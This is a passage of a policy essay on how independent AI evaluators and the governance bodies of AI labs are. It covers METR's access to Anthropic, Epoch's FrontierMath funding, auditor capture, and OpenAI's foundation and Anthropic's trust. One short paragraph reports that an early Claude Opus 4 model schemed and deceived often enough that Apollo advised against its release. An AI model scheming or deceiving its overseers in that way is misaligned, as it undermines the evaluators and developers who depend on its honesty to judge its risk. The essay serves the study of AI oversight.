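Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is defensible even on safety grounds, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would speed up the race. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in the kind of case where Cotra wants them to form their own. A second evaluator, with no ties to METR, could read the same evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR.

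Together, the reviews are strong evidence that METR has kept a critical stance towards a company it depends on for access. But METR has not yet published a conclusion that would seriously hurt Anthropic. In both autumn reviews, it agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. A finding of high risk just before a major release would be a much harder test of METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic and Anthropic's willingness to tolerate it.

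### Evaluators that work differently

Epoch AI names its funders and also takes paid work from labs, and one of these payments caused trouble. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models that Epoch launched in November 2024. Epoch disclosed the funding only on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with at most 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned only then who had paid for them.

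Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the o3 announcement, and he thought it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them, and Epoch kept back a separate set of problems to check that it hadn't.

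When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested the model itself and published a score of about 10%, even though OpenAI had paid it. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger version of the model, more computing power or a different selection of problems in its own test. The damage seems to have come from the contract, which gave OpenAI the test questions and control over what Epoch disclosed, rather than from Epoch favoring the model. A clause requiring immediate disclosure would have prevented most of the scandal without any loss of income.

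That same month, Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. Critics watching Epoch's funding could have missed this, because rules about grants and contracts don't affect what staff do next.

Apollo Research, a London group that tests whether models deceive the people supervising them, defends taking payment for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated" and that the field should model itself on larger, well-established industries. There is a good case for this, since charity may not grow as fast as the need for testing, and it seems odd to ask donors to pay for a trillion-dollar company's safety checks. The drawback is that a client who dislikes one tester's results can hire another.

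Apollo has still given unwelcome advice. In May 2025 Anthropic published Apollo's recommendation against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often. But Anthropic released a later version, in which it said the problem was largely fixed, so publishing the advice did it little harm. It would have been more impressive if the advice had been about the version customers were about to use.

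SaferAI bases its scores mainly on what companies publish, so no lab can cut off its access or redact its scores. But it could not have found the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates, and a lab with well-written policies may score better than its conduct deserves.

### The price of refusing money at Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, has taken the strict approach for much longer, testing products and publishing ratings without accepting advertising since 1936. It buys the products it tests, including dozens of cars a year, in ordinary shops so that manufacturers cannot send it specially prepared samples.

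There is decent evidence that the advertising it gave up would have been a danger. The economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz reported in 2006 that three American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds from companies that had advertised with them. They found no such pattern at two national newspapers. The bias seems to have cost readers little, because the favoured funds did about as well as those the magazines would otherwise have recommended. The study also suggests that some publications can take advertisers' money without favouring them, perhaps because they don't depend heavily on any single industry. An evaluator with only four or five possible clients is in a worse position because it depends more on each one.

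Consumer Reports has faced pressure and made mistakes despite its independence. In 1988 it rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because the car tipped up in its tests. Suzuki sued in 1996, and the case lasted eight years before the two sides settled without a payment or a retraction. A small nonprofit might have given in much sooner. In 2007 Consumer Reports withdrew its ratings of infant car seats after learning that an outside laboratory had run the side-impact crashes at much higher speeds than intended.

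Consumer Reports has kept its rule against taking company money largely because its subscribers pay for the ratings and want them to be accurate. It has made an exception for commissions, which it now earns when readers follow its links to retailers. METR gives its findings away, so it needs donors who also want accuracy. More importantly, an AI evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model the way Consumer Reports can buy a car, so refusing company money protects the evaluator less than it protects the magazine.

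### Who would choose the auditors?

Several proposals would make outside checks of AI companies routine. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI works on standards for other auditors to use and does not audit companies itself. Its standards have four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor can see and verify. Auditors get brief, limited access at the lowest level, while the highest is meant to be strong enough for rival countries to rely on. Unlike METR, AVERI has accepted donations from lab employees below executive rank.

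Brundage expects some of the demand for audits to come from customers, investors and insurers. Insurers would be particularly good judges of auditors, because they would have to pay if an audit missed something. But if insurers only ask to see a certificate, the lab will choose who issues it.

Dario Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the labs, as Anthropic has begun to do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reported that METR may publish what it finds and that Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic may still require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them. METR described a broader right for the November assessment, in which Anthropic could redact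 anything not already public.

Anthropic chose its evaluators, and it says that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet besides METR and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, it is working with the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture may do honest and competent work, but it has a lot to lose if its clients come to distrust Claude.

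Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose its examiners or remove them. Even with legal powers, examiners can adopt the bank's point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervision had failed. One employee told his team that "within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in". METR's six people at Anthropic have the same daily contact with their hosts but none of the legal protection.

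An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Once the audits start in 2028, these developers will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by refusing access. But audit laws usually let companies hire and pay their own auditors, as they do for financial accounts, and unless Illinois prevents this, developers will be able to choose lenient ones.

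An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had some of their readings checked. Later they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports.

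Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. Because all the rules changed at once, the trial cannot show whether payment, random assignment or the checks mattered most.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | If the company dislikes the auditor |
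|---|---|---|---|
| Audits to AVERI's standards | Usually the company, unless an insurer or customer insists | Usually the company | It can hire another |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, in METR's case | It can end the access |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | The company, unless the state decides otherwise | The company, unless the state decides otherwise | It must still have an audit, but may be able to switch |
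| Gujarat trial | Chance | A common pool | It has to accept the auditor |

AI companies could pay into a similar pool, with a public body assigning the auditors. That would address Apollo's complaint about pay without letting a lab pick its tester, and it would make evaluators less dependent on donors whose wealth is in Anthropic shares. The pool would be harder to run than Gujarat's, because auditors there measured known pollutants against a legal limit, while there is no agreed way to measure the risk that an AI system will escape control. At the October conference session that EconoTimes covered, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, complained that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent to compare.

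There are also very few qualified auditors. If a lab had only half a dozen to choose from, it would soon work with each of them again, and one bad relationship could affect years of audits. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators inside labs, including their funding, access and independence. If the proposal lets labs choose the evaluators and make the final decision on redactions, government funding would do little to reduce the labs' power over the results.

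## Trusts and foundations that control AI companies

A lab's board of directors can stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. Evaluators have neither power, although they can publish bad news about the lab. Stockholders normally elect the board, and most of them want profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given power over their boards to a separate body, a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

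A trust or foundation can hold an AI company to its mission only if its members gain nothing when the company earns more. It also needs the right to appoint and remove directors, early information about the risks (preferably not just from the executives it oversees), and protection from anyone who would abolish it for saying no.

Some foundations that control companies outside AI have used their power. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about three quarters of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In autumn 2025 it disagreed with the board over how fast to replace directors, and the chair and several other directors left. But the foundation wanted the company to compete better, so its success doesn't show that a foundation could make a company give up revenue.

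Ben & Jerry's is a less encouraging case. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Because Unilever owned the business, it was able to sell the Israeli operation to a local licensee, who kept selling in the territories. The board sued and later settled.

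### What a public benefit corporation promises

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. A PBC's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

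Only stockholders can sue directors for getting this balance wrong, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, about 24,000 shares would have been enough. People who fear harm from AI cannot sue on this ground unless they own that much stock. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed, disinterested and reasonable decision. Stockholders with a majority of the voting stock can end a company's PBC status, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

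PBC status therefore protects directors who put safety before profit, but does little to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that PBC status lets directors consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public, and presents the trust as a way to fill that gap.

### How OpenAI's board lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment but capped the returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above the caps. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion without getting a vote on that board.

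On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned four days later, after what *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an unprecedented employee revolt and huge pressure from investors.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it did not control the computing power and staff the company needed to keep working. Microsoft supplied the computing power and offered Altman a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which his dismissal put in doubt. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff. Three of the four who had voted to remove him left the board instead.

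The board may also have lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She was a party to the dispute, so her account warrants some caution.

The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop something dangerous. The directors barely explained their decision, which gave employees little reason to support them. A law firm that reviewed the decision later attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety. Staff might react differently to a board that halted a release and published alarming test results. But the episode shows that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff and the chips can move to another company within days.

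### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and attorneys general can go to court to enforce this. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, were both looking into the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

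OpenAI's new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

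The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring on several conditions:

- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

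The first condition is stronger than ordinary PBC law because it forbids directors from weighing safety against profit. The main weakness was that the two boards shared most of their members. At the time of the restructuring, everyone on the foundation's board, including Altman, was also a director of the company, except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. To overrule the company, most of the foundation's directors would have had to oppose a board they also sat on. The attorneys general required the foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year, which helps a little.

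There is no public sign that the committee has ever halted a release. The attorneys general have a better record, because OpenAI dropped its published plan to end the nonprofit's control after talking to them. They also had advantages that the 2023 board lacked. OpenAI's employees could not remove a state official by threatening to resign, and the officials did not depend on Microsoft's computers.

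Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 to enforce its original mission, arguing that its leaders had betrayed the charity he had funded. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial. The case went to trial in 2026, and in May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the verdict, which left open whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. Because Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, even a sincere complaint was bound to look like a business tactic.

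### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so attorneys general do not have the same authority over it. It relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, which let the trust elect one of five directors at first, then two, and finally three, a majority.

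The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. A LessWrong user, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, notes that the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules about who can serve. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026:

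- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports his view. The first trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, but none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in that field. However, trustees can ask experts for advice, and a former central banker has experience resisting pressure from markets and politicians. The trustees' own expertise matters most if executives understate a risk to them.

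The trust's directors became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and they held four of the seven seats. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left the board with three of the trust's directors and three others. loops points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could generally break a tie.

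Anthropic says in its filing that the trust's directors will make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. This remains true when a seat is empty, though the trust may then have no working majority. The trust had the right to a majority for more than four months and did not use it, though finding a director for a company about to go public may take time.

### What the prospectus tells investors

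Anthropic divides control among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the board |
| F | The seven founders, through a company they own | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| A | The public and the founders | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

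The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot change the result of any vote. Founders often keep control when they take a technology company public, and Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in having given most of its board seats to people without shares.

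Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the founders' 50.1% of the votes. If most of them cannot agree, their votes follow the public's. The founders lose this share after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. Until then, they can keep their votes even if they give away nearly all their stock, so their pledge to donate 80% of it won't weaken their control.

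The trust has less power than its share of the board suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice. *Who controls powerful AI?* (KSL) explains that the trustees' control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

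The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appears to have chosen both, so it has some influence over safety decisions that reach the board. But the two men rely on the company for the information they would need to challenge management.

### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it called the trust an experiment and said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also quoted the company's lawyers, who had written that the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust, without mentioning the public, whose interests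 it is meant to protect.

The exact rules for overriding Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are hard to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives a threshold of 75% of the voting power until November 2025, but the wiki's own check found that this was only one of two routes and excluded some shares. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any other way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

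The terms of Anthropic's trust were still secret when the company began to seek public investors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions. loops describes a weaker power. The company must warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and the trust can presumably try to stop them through its directors, which works only if those directors agree and have enough votes.

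The prospectus filed later that month contained part of the answer. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trust. These are the people the trust would most need to restrain if it tried to stop a profitable release. On this reading, Anthropic's staff could defeat the trust by voting with the founders, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did to defeat their board.

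Having some way to correct the trustees is partly a reasonable precaution, because trustees who choose their own successors could make a terrible mistake. The founders and employees also know the company far better than outside investors do, and many joined because they worried about AI. But both groups own a lot of Anthropic stock, and the trust's designers created it because they did not want people with a financial stake to have the final say.

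### The trust and the weakened safety policy

The trust is not publicly known to have supported, opposed or changed the February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which withdrew Anthropic's promise to pause. Under the previous version, the board had to approve any change in consultation with the trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, the trustees knew about the plan and could advise on it. The trust had appointed at least two of the directors, Kreps and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and there is no public sign that either objected.

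Parallax (2026) argues in an AI-written blog post, *Three Trustees With No Equity Refused the Pentagon. Now Shareholders Are Next*, that the revision cannot count against the trust because its directors became a majority only seven weeks later. That is fair as far as formal power goes, but the trust could have published its objections in February, and from April it could have asked its directors to reopen the question. The trustees may have agreed with the revision, as some independent researchers did, in which case their silence gives outsiders no evidence of either weakness or strength.

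Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's demands over military use of Claude in February, before the trust had its majority, so by the post's own reasoning its title is wrong to credit the trustees with the refusal. Amodei and the other founders had enough power to refuse on their own. A case in which the trustees wanted something the founders did not would be much more informative, but none is publicly known.

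### Could a quiet trust be working?

A trust's inactivity alone doesn't show whether it has power. A powerless trust would rarely act, but defenders can reply that a strong one would rarely need to, because an executive who expects the trustees to reject a plan will drop it before anyone outside hears of it. This is a serious argument, since oversight may be most useful in deterring such proposals.

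OpenAI's dealings with the attorneys general provide evidence of deterrence. The company announced a plan, met with officials who could sue the company, and then dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Similar evidence at Anthropic would be a dated draft that executives changed because they expected the trust to object. It would also help to know whether the trust had ever rejected a director management wanted, or asked for test results and received them in full.

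Timing could provide a rougher test. If the trust deters executives through its directors, Anthropic should have become more cautious than similar labs after April 2026, and less cautious after Kreps left. One month is too short to show much, and the surge of public alarm in September would confuse a longer comparison. A yearly list of the warnings Anthropic gave the trust, and of any plans that changed afterwards, would be better evidence. The company could publish the number of warnings and what happened next without revealing technical secrets.

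Deterrence also requires executives to believe that the trustees would win an open fight. Since November 2023, executives have had reason to doubt this, especially at a company whose founders and employees can overrule the trust. The trustees could make their threat more credible by agreeing with staff in advance which test results should stop a release. Employees who had accepted that rule would be harder to rally against trustees who enforced it.
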